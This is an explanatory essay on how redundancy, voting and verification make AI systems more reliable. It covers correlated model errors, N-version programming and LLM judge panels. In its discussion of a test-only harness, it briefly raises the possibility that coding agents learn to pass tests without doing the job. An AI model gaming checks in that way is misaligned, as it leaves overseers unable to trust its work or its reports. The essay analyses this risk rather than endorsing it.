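# When redundancy and verification make AI systems more reliable, and how to test their assumptions

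## What redundancy and verification are for, and what they assume

Redundancy and verification are the two standard ways to build a dependable system from parts that sometimes fail. Redundancy means several components do the same job, so that if one fails another can carry on. An airliner with two engines, for example, can land on one. Verification means one component checks another's output before anyone relies on it, as an auditor checks a company's accounts. Engineers used both in hardware long before large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude that produce text and code. These models still make mistakes, so people who build systems around them use the same methods. They put a question to several models and take the majority answer, have one model check another, run tests, ask for a machine-checkable proof, or have a person do the final check.

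In software development, for example, one model writes a change to a program, a second model reviews it, a suite of automatic tests runs, and a person approves the result. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses roughly this process. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a product announcement from March 2026, a team of AI agents (models that work through a task in several steps, using tools) reviews nearly every change the company's engineers propose. Each agent looks for a different class of problem, and a further step checks the findings against how the code behaves, as Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* explains. The share of changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before the tool was introduced to 54% afterwards. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, which suggests that false alarms are rare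 but doesn't measure how many bugs the agents missed.

In that system, a person still gave the approval. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes how an agent on Anthropic's Claude Code team commonly handles failed checks and reviewers' comments after an engineer proposes a change. In November 2026, Anthropic launched a beta of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review changes, fix them and, under a policy, approve them (Pogorelec, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, 2026). AI models or automatic tests can now do all four steps.

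Four steps are safer than one only if later steps can catch mistakes made in earlier ones. Suppose a program divides by the length of a list and crashes when the list is empty. The reviewing model might miss this bug, but a test with an empty list will expose it regardless of the review. A second bug could arise from a request to email every customer "who has not ordered in 90 days", which doesn't specify whether to include people who have never ordered. If the writing model includes them, the reviewing model may well do the same, because it works from the same sentence. If a model also wrote the tests from that sentence, the tests will require those people to be on the list. The person at the end then sees a favourable review and passing tests that all depend on the same interpretation of an ambiguous phrase.

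An extra step can also make things worse, since a reviewer that can edit code may break code that was correct. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (July 2026), an experiment in which one model drafts a program and another reviews it, therefore compares the correctness of the final program with that of the draft, which is a stricter test than whether the review seems plausible. It also counts the reviewer's fixes and new errors separately.

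### The terms

A component is any part that produces or checks an answer, such as a model, a test suite or a person. Its error rate, *q*, is the share of inputs on which it is wrong, and *p* = 1 − *q* is the share on which it is right. The error rate depends on the mix of inputs. A model that fails on 2% of short tasks and 40% of long ones has a higher overall error rate when more of its tasks are long. Reliability engineers call the mix of inputs a system receives in actual use its operational profile.

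Two components have independent errors when knowing that one failed on an input gives no information about whether the other did. Suppose two reviewers each misjudge 10% of the changes they see. If their errors are independent, both misjudge the same change 1% of the time. If their errors overlap completely, both misjudge the same 10% of changes, and the second reviewer adds nothing. The error correlation, ρ, is 0 when the errors have no linear association and 1 when they overlap completely. At ρ = 0.5, both reviewers are wrong on 5.5% of changes, more than five times the rate for independent errors. The all-wrong rate, *w*, is the share of inputs on which every component is wrong.

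A common cause is a single source that makes several components fail together, such as shared training data, a shared prompt, or an ambiguous instruction like the one about 90 days. Errors can also coincide without a common cause, because some inputs are hard for every component.

When several components produce outputs, the system needs a combining rule to turn them into one. The rule can be a majority vote, a router that picks which model to trust, or a requirement that every checker accept the output.

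A verifier is a component that accepts or rejects proposed answers, and two rates describe its performance. The true-accept rate, *t*, is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-accept rate, *f*, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. For example, if 20 of 100 proposed changes are faulty, a verifier with *t* = 95% and *f* = 30% accepts 76 of the 80 sound changes and 6 of the 20 faulty ones. The share of faulty changes falls from 20% of those proposed to about 7% of those accepted, but the verifier also rejects 4 sound changes.

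The average *f* doesn't show whether repeating a check will help, though. A rate of 30% could mean that each wrong answer has a 30% chance of being accepted on any one check, or that the verifier always accepts three wrong answers in ten and always catches the other seven. Running the same check again helps a great deal in the first case and not at all in the second. A class of wrong answers that a verifier accepts nearly every time is called a blind spot. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, recommends measuring *f* on the errors that the answering model actually makes, because a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still share blind spots with the model it checks.

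### Six assumptions

The four-step arrangement can improve on its first step even when some of the six assumptions below hold only partly. But all six are needed to expect each added step to cut the remaining errors by a large and predictable factor.

1. The components rarely fail on the same inputs. On 13 November 2026 departures stopped across the United States for about five hours, after an update to the network connecting the air traffic control system led to a reboot and a crash, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said that early findings pointed to a contractor updating old equipment at a remote location, as Berger and Rose reported in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (2026). The country has hundreds of airports, and their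 number was no protection, because they all depended on that network.

2. Each component is good enough to add information. For a verifier this means that *t* must exceed *f*: it has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. The colleague who signs whatever lands on the desk has a true-accept rate of 100% and a false-accept rate of 100%, and the signature carries no news. Nobody has to be lazy for this to happen. Anthropic reports hearing from customers that developers are so stretched that many changes get a skim.

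3. The combining rule itself works. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read official web pages on nine chemical substances, ten times each, and kept every hazard code that a majority of the models reported. The vote masked 36 of the 37 failures by single models. It failed once, when a server error wiped out one model's answer. That left two voters who had to agree, and one of them had omitted a code. The weak spot was the fallback for a missing vote, which few people would think to test. (The best of the three models, on its own, made no mistake in 90 runs, so the panel did not clearly beat it, although nine substances are too few to settle the matter.)

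A combining rule can also discard what a component found. *More Effort or a Different Model?*, a November 2026 experiment, gave AI reviewers patches that looked plausible but were wrong. One of the models, Anthropic's Haiku at a high effort setting, accepted 28 wrong patches, although 16 of those reviews had named the defect. A pipeline that reads only the verdict would ship those 16 patches.

4. Someone or something can recognise a wrong answer at acceptable cost. A proofreader spots a misspelt name at a glance but cannot tell that a date of birth is wrong without a trip to the archive. Code has both kinds of fault. Anthropic gives the case of a one-line change that looked routine and would have broken the login system of a live service; the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. The reviewing agents did catch it, but such reviews average 20 minutes and cost $15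 to $25 each, at a company where code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year. A check that is affordable for one change may not be affordable for all of them.

5. Nothing is selecting for the errors that the checker misses. The typing mistakes left in a letter after a spelling check are mostly real words in the wrong place, "form" for "from", because the checker has removed the rest. AI systems often make this selection much stronger by trying again until something passes. Any wrong answer that leaves such a loop is one that got past the checker, and Han makes the same point about checks in series: the later ones face only the errors that fooled the earlier ones.

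6. The tests resemble actual use. In July 2026 Microsoft shipped a fix to the gateway servers in front of Microsoft 365, its office software, and the fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain type of load. By the account of Microsoft's initial report that Woodruff gives in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (2026), the bug sat in production worldwide for over three months. Whatever tests the fix had passed evidently did not include that load. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, so this is an old problem that AI systems inherit.

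Several of these assumptions can fail in one system at once. In July 2026 the programmer Robert C. Martin wrote that he no longer read any of the code his agents produced. He surrounded them with tests and quality measures and felt "very high confidence" in the code that passed. Seemann, who quotes this in *Releasing AI-generated software* (2026), notes that Martin later backed away from using such a harness, and adds that programmers often misread code and that reviews let some defects through. That seems right, so the case for or against Martin's method depends on whether the tests miss the same defects, whether the agents have learned to pass them without doing the job, and whether the tests cover what users will do. It cannot rest on whether a person reads the code, because a human reader is one more component that makes errors and may share the same misunderstanding of the request.

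### Von Neumann's unreliable parts

John von Neumann worked out the first full theory of how to get dependable behaviour from undependable parts in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, published in 1956). His parts, which he called organs or neurons, were simple switches with a few inputs and one output, and each had a small probability ε of giving the wrong output. He asked whether a designer could build a machine of any size from such switches and keep the probability of a wrong final result below a chosen limit.

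A machine cannot be more reliable than the switch that delivers its final output. Running everything three times and taking a majority vote does not remove this limit, because unreliable switches also have to take the vote. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared the problem to the old question of who will watch the watchman.

Von Neumann gave two answers. The first works within the limit and keeps errors under control by building every stage in triplicate and taking a majority vote. Even in the most favourable arrangement, this works only if each switch errs less than one time in six, and the construction he could prove would work needed an error rate below 0.73%. It also needs far too many parts to be practical. The number of parts roughly triples with each further step in the longest chain of operations, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about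 2 × 10⁷⁶ of them.

The second answer, multiplexing, avoids relying on a single last switch by carrying each message on a bundle of many lines. The bundle means "yes" when nearly all of its lines are active and "no" when hardly any are. If the share of active lines drifts towards the middle, special stages push it back to the nearer end. With enough lines, the probability of failure becomes as small as desired. In an example Shannon cites, the switches fail once in 200 operations, and 60,000-fold redundancy reduces the failure probability of the multiplexed version to 10⁻²⁰.

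Both results rest on an assumption von Neumann stated explicitly, that every switch misfires with exactly the probability ε, independently of the state of the rest of the machine and of every other misfire. He called a more general assumption, in which failures depend on the state of the machine and on each other, "a good deal more realistic", but used the simpler one. Multiplexing needs extra wiring to keep that simpler assumption true. Lines that have just come from the same switch are all correct or all wrong together, so a scrambler mixes the lines of a bundle between stages. He warned that without this scrambling, errors may grow instead of cancelling.

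Vacuum tubes in separate sockets come fairly close to meeting the independence assumption, since one tube's burning out mostly has nothing to do with the others. Three copies of a language model do not, and three different models may not either. As Tunctürk and colleagues point out, the classical designs that vote on replicated outputs assume independent replicas and a voter that never fails, and both assumptions are doubtful for models that share prompts and data. Towards the end of the lectures, von Neumann also called the constant ε unrealistic, because a switch may be more likely to fail on some inputs than on others. For AI systems, this variation largely explains why independence is doubtful. When the same inputs raise every component's error rate, the components fail together, even if no signal passes between them.

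## Majority voting with independent and with shared errors

The usual argument for majority voting goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who asked in 1785 how often a jury reaches the right verdict. His jury theorem assumes that voters choose between two answers, that each voter is wrong with the same probability *q*, and that their errors are independent. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate falls towards zero if *q* is below one half and rises towards 100% if *q* is above one half.

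In a panel of three, the majority is wrong when exactly two voters are wrong, which has probability 3*q*²(1 − *q*), or when all three are, which has probability *q*³. With *q* = 10%, the majority's error rate is 2.7% + 0.1% = 2.8%, which is lower than a single voter's. With *q* = 60%, it is 43.2% + 21.6% = 64.8%, which is higher.

To prove the general case, add two voters to a panel of 2*m* − 1. The newcomers can change the result only if a single vote decided it. They correct a wrong majority if both of them are right, and they overturn a right one if both are wrong. The difference between these two probabilities is the change in the majority's error rate:

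C(2m − 1, m) × (pq)^m × (q − p)

Here C(2*m* − 1, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* voters out of 2*m* − 1. The change is negative whenever *q* is smaller than *p*. For *q* = 10%, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, 0.86% and 0.27% in successive steps. The limit follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of wrong votes in a very large panel settles close to *q*. The error rate falls slowly when *q* is just below one half. It takes about 90 voters who are each wrong 40% of the time to match three who are each wrong 10% of the time.

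With more than two possible answers, the wrong votes may split among different wrong answers, and the vote may then produce no majority instead of a majority for a wrong answer. The calculations here count both outcomes as failures.

Majority voting can also be less accurate than the best voter alone when the voters differ in quality. Suppose one voter is wrong 1% of the time and two others are each wrong 20% of the time. The two weaker voters are both wrong on 4% of questions, and they then outvote the strong voter even if it is right. On another 0.32% of questions, the strong voter and exactly one of the weaker voters are wrong. The majority is therefore wrong 4.3% of the time, more than four times as often as the strong voter alone. When the strong voter disagrees with both of the others, it is right about six times as often as it is wrong, so the best rule for this panel is to ignore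 the weaker votes.

### A shared cause and a faulty count

Suppose three voters are each wrong 10% of the time, and a fifth of each voter's errors come from one common cause, such as a misleading sentence in a shared prompt. Reliability engineers analyze such cases with the beta-factor model, which splits each component's failures into those that affect all components at once and those that occur independently.

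On 2% of questions, the common cause makes all three voters wrong. On the other 98%, each voter errs independently with probability (10% − 2%) / 98%, or about 8.2%, so the majority is wrong 1.9% of the time. The majority's overall error rate is 2% + 98% × 1.9% = 3.9%, compared with 2.8% for fully independent voters.

The combining rule can fail too. If it fails on 1% of questions, independently of the voters, the total error rate rises from 3.9% to 4.8%. Adding voters reduces only the contribution from the voters' independent errors. Even an unlimited number of voters would leave an error rate of 3.0%, which is higher than the 2.8% for three independent voters with a combining rule that never fails.

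Which of the two terms matters more depends on the system. Tunctürk and colleagues applied the same two formulas to their panel of three models reading hazard codes. Assuming independent errors and a perfect count, they estimated that the panel would fail on 3.5% to 6.1% of inputs. When they attributed all of the best model's failures to a common cause, only the upper figure rose, to 7.1%, because the best model rarely failed. A combining rule that failed 5% of the time raised the range to 8.3% to 10.8%, which removed most of the panel's advantage over the middle model. For that system, checking the code that counts the votes would be a better use of time than looking for a more diverse third model.

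### How much two components overlap

The beta-factor model assumes one particular pattern of overlap. For two components, an exact formula covers every pattern. Let *X*₁ equal 1 when the first component is wrong and 0 when it is right, and define *X*₂ in the same way for the second. The chance that both are wrong is the average of *X*₁*X*₂. The error correlation ρ is that average minus *q*₁*q*₂, divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)) and √(*q*₂(1 − *q*₂)). Rearranging gives

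P(both wrong) = q₁q₂ + ρ √( q₁(1 − q₁) q₂(1 − q₂) )

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) give the same identity in terms of covariance in *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the theory of redundant software. The probability that both components are wrong is at most the smaller of *q*₁ and *q*₂, because they cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. It is at least *q*₁ + *q*₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative.

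If two components have error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong on 0.5% of inputs when their errors are independent and on 2.5% when ρ = 0.3. They can both be wrong on at most 5% of inputs. Even then ρ is about 0.69 rather than 1, because components with different error rates cannot have exactly the same errors.

For a given correlation, assuming independence underestimates joint failures by a larger factor when the components are more reliable. Two components that each fail on one in 1,000 inputs would fail together on one in a million if they were independent. With ρ = 0.3, they fail together on about 300 in a million.

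### The effective number of votes

For a larger panel, one can ask how many independent voters would give an equally steady vote. Suppose *n* voters have the same error rate *q*, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the share of wrong votes adds up *n* variances of *q*(1 − *q*) and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρ*q*(1 − *q*), all divided by *n*²:

Variance = q(1 − q) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

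For independent voters, the variance is *q*(1 − *q*) divided by the number of voters. Setting this equal to the variance for correlated voters gives the effective number of votes, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.3, three voters are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, ten to 2.7 and a hundred to 3.3. Going from ten voters to a hundred adds only about half an effective vote because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.33 here.

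Putting the effective number of votes into Condorcet's formula can give a badly wrong answer. The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, but the majority's error rate also depends on how the shared errors are distributed across questions. For three voters, the majority's error rate is the sum of the three pairwise overlaps (the rates at which each pair is wrong together) minus twice *w*, the rate at which all three are wrong. Suppose each voter is wrong 10% of the time and each pair is wrong together on 2.65% of questions, as in the common-cause example above. Then ρ is 0.18 and the effective number of votes is 2.2. If the three overlaps fall on the same questions, the majority is wrong 2.65% of the time. If they fall on three separate sets of questions, it is wrong 8% of the time.

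A cleverer combining rule does not remove the ceiling either. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, studied a model of voters in which each has a hidden score, made up partly of a factor common to all of them and partly of its own noise, and errs when the score falls below a threshold. They proved that even the best possible rule, applied to infinitely many voters, keeps an error rate above zero. For voters who are each wrong 10% of the time and whose hidden scores have a correlation of 0.3, their formula gives a floor of about 1%. (A correlation between hidden scores is a different quantity from ρ, so the two figures of 0.3 in this section are not comparable.)

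### N-version programming

Software engineers faced the problem of shared errors decades before language models. Running several copies of one program doesn't protect against its bugs, because every copy contains them. So in 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification, a computer runs all of them, and a vote decides the output.

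Some real systems used this idea. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the programs disagreed. Some advocates argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because voting would compensate, and one suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

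All of this depended on failures being independent. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which reads radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

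Six of the programs never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst was right on 99%. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can compute the angle at one of them and test whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This omission made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed the fault to a poor grasp of geometry, not to the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment.

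Voting still helped a great deal. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the average three-version system failed on 0.004%. If the versions' errors had been independent, the three-version average would have been about 0.0001%. Reliability also varied widely around these averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

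### The dispute that followed

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the experiment had not followed the discipline that N-version programming requires. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), quote Avizienis as saying that the results measured a "casual programming process". The critics cited an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which programmers removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted and only one pair of those faults was identical.

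Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence. A vote fails when several programs fail on the same input, and different faults can cause this. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested for such shared failures. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs did test for them, and a group that included one of the critics also concluded that the programs did not fail independently.

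The reply is convincing on that point, though it presents the critics' views only through quotations their opponents chose. It doesn't show that stricter methods would fail to reduce the overlap, and Knight and Leveson did not claim this. They had tested one small program, and they concluded that nobody should calculate the reliability of a critical system by assuming independence.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for systems that require extremely low failure rates. US aviation rules, for example, are usually taken to allow a critical system no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To be 99% confident of such a rate from testing alone would take about 4.6 billion hours without a failure.

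*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. When run on a million inputs, the 48 versions had 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them. Majority votes among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, more than half of the single versions' failures came from one bad program, which the other two in a panel could usually outvote. The worst panels still failed on 419 inputs. Voting removed errors peculiar to one program much more effectively than errors that many programs shared.

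### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs could fail together even if their authors never communicated. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a specification, and let θ(*x*) be the share of them that fail on input *x*. This share measures how difficult the input is. If two programs are picked at random, their failures on any given input are independent, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

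P(both fail) = average of θ² = q² + variance of θ

The first term is the prediction from independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is hardly ever true. Comparing this with the two-component identity shows that ρ equals the variance of θ divided by *q*(1 − *q*). Programs that rarely fail can therefore still have highly correlated errors if difficulty varies enough between inputs.

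Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent. The gap can be far wider when failures are rare. In a worked example from Littlewood and colleagues, a program fails on 0.58% of inputs on average because a few inputs are very difficult. Two such programs both fail on 0.37% of inputs, about 110 times the 0.0034% expected if they failed independently.

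Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many versions a panel would need. They had no data on input difficulty, so they assumed a distribution in which programs fail on 0.02% of inputs on average and no input causes more than 10% of them to fail. Under that assumption, a panel needed 17 versions to get below one failure in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent.

### Deliberately different methods

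If programs fail together because the same inputs are difficult for everyone, it should help to develop them with methods that lead to failures on different inputs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to this case. Methods A and B have separate difficulty functions, θ_A and θ_B. The chance that a program from each fails on the same input is *q*_A*q*_B plus the covariance of the two functions, which, unlike a variance, can be negative.

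Suppose inputs are split evenly between two kinds. Method A produces programs that fail on 2% of the first kind and 18% of the second, and method B does the reverse, so every program fails on 10% of inputs overall. Two programs from method A both fail on 1.64% of inputs, but a program from A and a program from B both fail on 0.36%, which is less than the 1% expected if failures were independent.

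Such opposed methods are hard to find, and Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They think methods nearly always differ somewhat, so two equally good methods should do better than one method used twice. But if the second method is much worse, its extra failures can outweigh the benefit of using a different method.

The advantage is also less certain for a majority vote than for a system that needs only one working component. In a reactor shutdown system where either of two programs can trigger the shutdown, mixing equally good methods reduces the expected failure rate. Littlewood and colleagues note that in a two-out-of-three vote, three different methods can do worse than one method used three times, even if all of them have the same average error rate. This can happen when each pair of methods fails together on a different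 set of inputs, because the vote is then wrong on all of those inputs.

### When more votes lower accuracy

Varying difficulty also means that more votes can make a system less accurate, even when each voter is right most of the time. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, and each voter is wrong 10% of the time on easy questions and 60% of the time on hard ones, with independent errors on any given question. A single voter is wrong 20% of the time overall, well below one half. But Condorcet's condition has to hold for each question separately, and it fails on the hard ones. Extra votes therefore reduce errors on easy questions but increase them on hard ones.

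| Voters | Independent errors, 10% each | Common cause behind a fifth of those errors | Mix of easy and hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.5% | 14.3% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 14.4% |
| Very many | 0% | 2.0% | 20% |

In the mixed case, the first few votes help because they correct most of the errors on easy questions. Beyond five voters, the added losses on hard questions outweigh the remaining gains on easy ones. A very large panel gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong, so its error rate is the same as a single voter's.

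Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern for programs. In one of their examples, seven versions were the best number. In another, 60% of programs failed on a small set of inputs and none failed on the rest, so every added pair of versions made the system worse. They proved that voting cannot raise the average failure rate if no input makes more than half of the programs fail. The same is true when some inputs do, provided that the inputs in any range of failure rates above one half are no more common than those in the range equally far below it. For example, inputs on which 70% to 80% of programs fail must be no more common than inputs on which 20% to 30% fail.

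You can't tell from an ordinary accuracy score whether this condition holds. A voter in the mixed case that is wrong on 20% of questions overall gets the same score as one with a 20% chance of error on every question. But a majority vote of seven lowers the error rate to only 14.4% in the mixed case, compared with 3.3% when every question has the same chance of error.

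## How often language models make the same mistakes, and whether mixing models helps

A vote among language models helps only to the extent that the models fail on different questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from HuggingFace's public leaderboard, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's public leaderboard, Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

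When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question there has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Two models can exceed these chance rates even if they have little else in common, because people who write exams choose wrong options that look right, and both models may pick the same tempting one.

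Models from different suppliers can still make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two.

### Nine judges and about two votes

Many developers use panels of models to judge the output of other models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. The judges labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had also labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

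The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent votes by the formula in the previous section. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member, scoring 77.7% against 84.2% on one and 88.7% against 91.2% on the other. Kohli also simulated independent judges with the same individual error patterns, and their majority was right about 94% of the time on the first set.

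The nine judges were all right on 290 pairs and all wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, they would be expected to all be wrong on less than one pair. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, so about one in eleven was wrong. Weighting the votes by accuracy or rewording the question hardly helped. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Ambiguity can't be the main cause of these errors, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed. Some of the errors may still be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most of the human readers took the other way.

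### The ceiling on votes and routers

If every model gives a wrong answer, no rule that picks one of those answers can be right, so the accuracy of any such rule is at most 1 − *w*, where *w* is the all-wrong rate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applies this limit to votes, routers and cascades, which send a question to a cheap model first and then to another if the first model's confidence seems low. The limit doesn't cover systems in which a further model reads all the answers and writes a new one.

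The limit also caps the gain over the best single model at the share of questions that model gets wrong minus *w*. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The best model solved 83.6% of them, and all 67 failed on 5.2%. A perfect router would therefore score 94.8%, a gain of 11.2 percentage points.

Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine *w* for three or more models, though developers often use the average correlation to decide whether combining models is worthwhile. In the previous section's panel of three, *w* is 2.65% if all three pairs share errors on the same questions. If each pair shares errors on different questions, *w* is zero and a perfect router never fails. The error rates and correlations are the same in both cases.

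One can still estimate *w* from the correlations by assuming a hidden-score model like the one Turkmen and colleagues used. On MATH-500, this predicts an all-wrong rate of 2.1%, or 2.3% if each pair of models has its own correlation. The measured rate was about two and a half times the 2.1% prediction, but it rests on only 17 of 330 problems. The prediction was accurate for two models but fell further below the measured rate as Chen added more.

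A common cause, as in the previous section's beta-factor model, would produce this pattern. If it defeats every model on a share π of questions, and each of *m* models errs independently with probability *a* on the rest, then

w = π + (1 − π) × a^m

The hidden-score model has no such block of questions, so its predicted *w* keeps falling as the pool grows instead of levelling off at π.

The marking program is one possible common cause. If it rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form, it will mark every model wrong on the same problems. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model, Qwen3-235B, attempt each of the 500 MATH-500 problems twelve times. Liu's program accepted at least one answer on all but 7 problems, so by Liu's marking this model solved at least 10 of the 17 problems that every model in Chen's data got wrong. Qwen3-235B had twelve chances at each problem rather than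 one, but Chen's 67 models together also had many. This gives some reason to suspect the marking program, and Chen's figure for MATH-500 may therefore be too high.

Chen's programming result avoids this difficulty because tests checked the code by running it. All 18 models failed on 5 of 63 hard problems (7.9%), again about three times the predicted rate. The sample is small, but it suggests that marking alone doesn't explain the gap between the observed and predicted rates.

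Faulty or unfair questions can also raise *w*. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions and inspected the five that every model got wrong. One question depended on a document that the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. Only the other two look like plain failures by the models, which chose a more concrete option when the correct one was "both" or "none".

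### How far real systems fall below the ceiling

A low all-wrong rate means only that at least one model on the panel usually has the right answer. The combining rule must still select that answer. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

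Routers have not done much better. Chen trained or prompted four of them to choose among 15 models, and the best captured 9% of the possible gain, a result statistically indistinguishable from zero. One of the four, a language model given a description of each candidate's strengths, sent every question to the model with the best overall score. Chen's explanation is that a question's wording carries little information about which strong model will get it right when the models disagree.

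Related models can also outvote a better one. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images. A vote among them scored 86.7%, and the best single model scored 86.3%. On about 95% of the questions, at least one model was right. On 2.5%, the best model was right and the majority was wrong. Five of the 17 models belonged to the same family, Qwen2.5-VL, so any wrong answer they shared got at least five votes.

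### Shared errors in numerical estimates

Averaging has the same weakness as voting. Some researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents, and average the estimates of several models. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared six such simulators with real survey results for 60 questions in 12 countries, and found that 58% of the variance in their errors came from error that all six shared. If 40% of people chose an answer and all six simulators estimated about 60%, their average would be about 20 points too high, and comparing the simulators with each other would not reveal the error.

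However, about two thirds of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancels when a researcher compares two countries. If the estimates for France and Japan are both 20 points too high, the difference between them is still right. The average error was 19.9 points for single countries and 16.6 points for differences. Adding more simulators would not remove the constant error, but a few human answers can. Zerhoudi measured it with real answers from seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five, which reduced their average error from 19.4 to 12.9 points.

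*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. These figures overstate how alike the models' mistakes are, because the study defines error as the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, although neither could have done better.

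### Evidence that agreement works

Liu's experiment had more favourable results for combining models. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve candidate solutions to each problem. Four models from different developers, including Qwen3-235B, then each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates. The system chose the candidate whose final answer matched the most answers from these four models.

Liu compared this method with process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. All the methods chose from the same twelve candidates. On MATH-500, the panel's choice was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 92.8% and 94.6% for two process reward models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 29.3% and 32.3%, though chance could explain the lead over the better reward model. The panel also beat a majority vote among the twelve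 candidates. Its largest gain over that vote was on a 2024 mathematics competition, where it solved 17 of 30 problems and the vote solved 11.

Agreement was also a useful sign that an answer was right. All four panel members gave the same answer on 85% of MATH-500 problems, and that answer was right 99.5% of the time. On GPQA, unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time.

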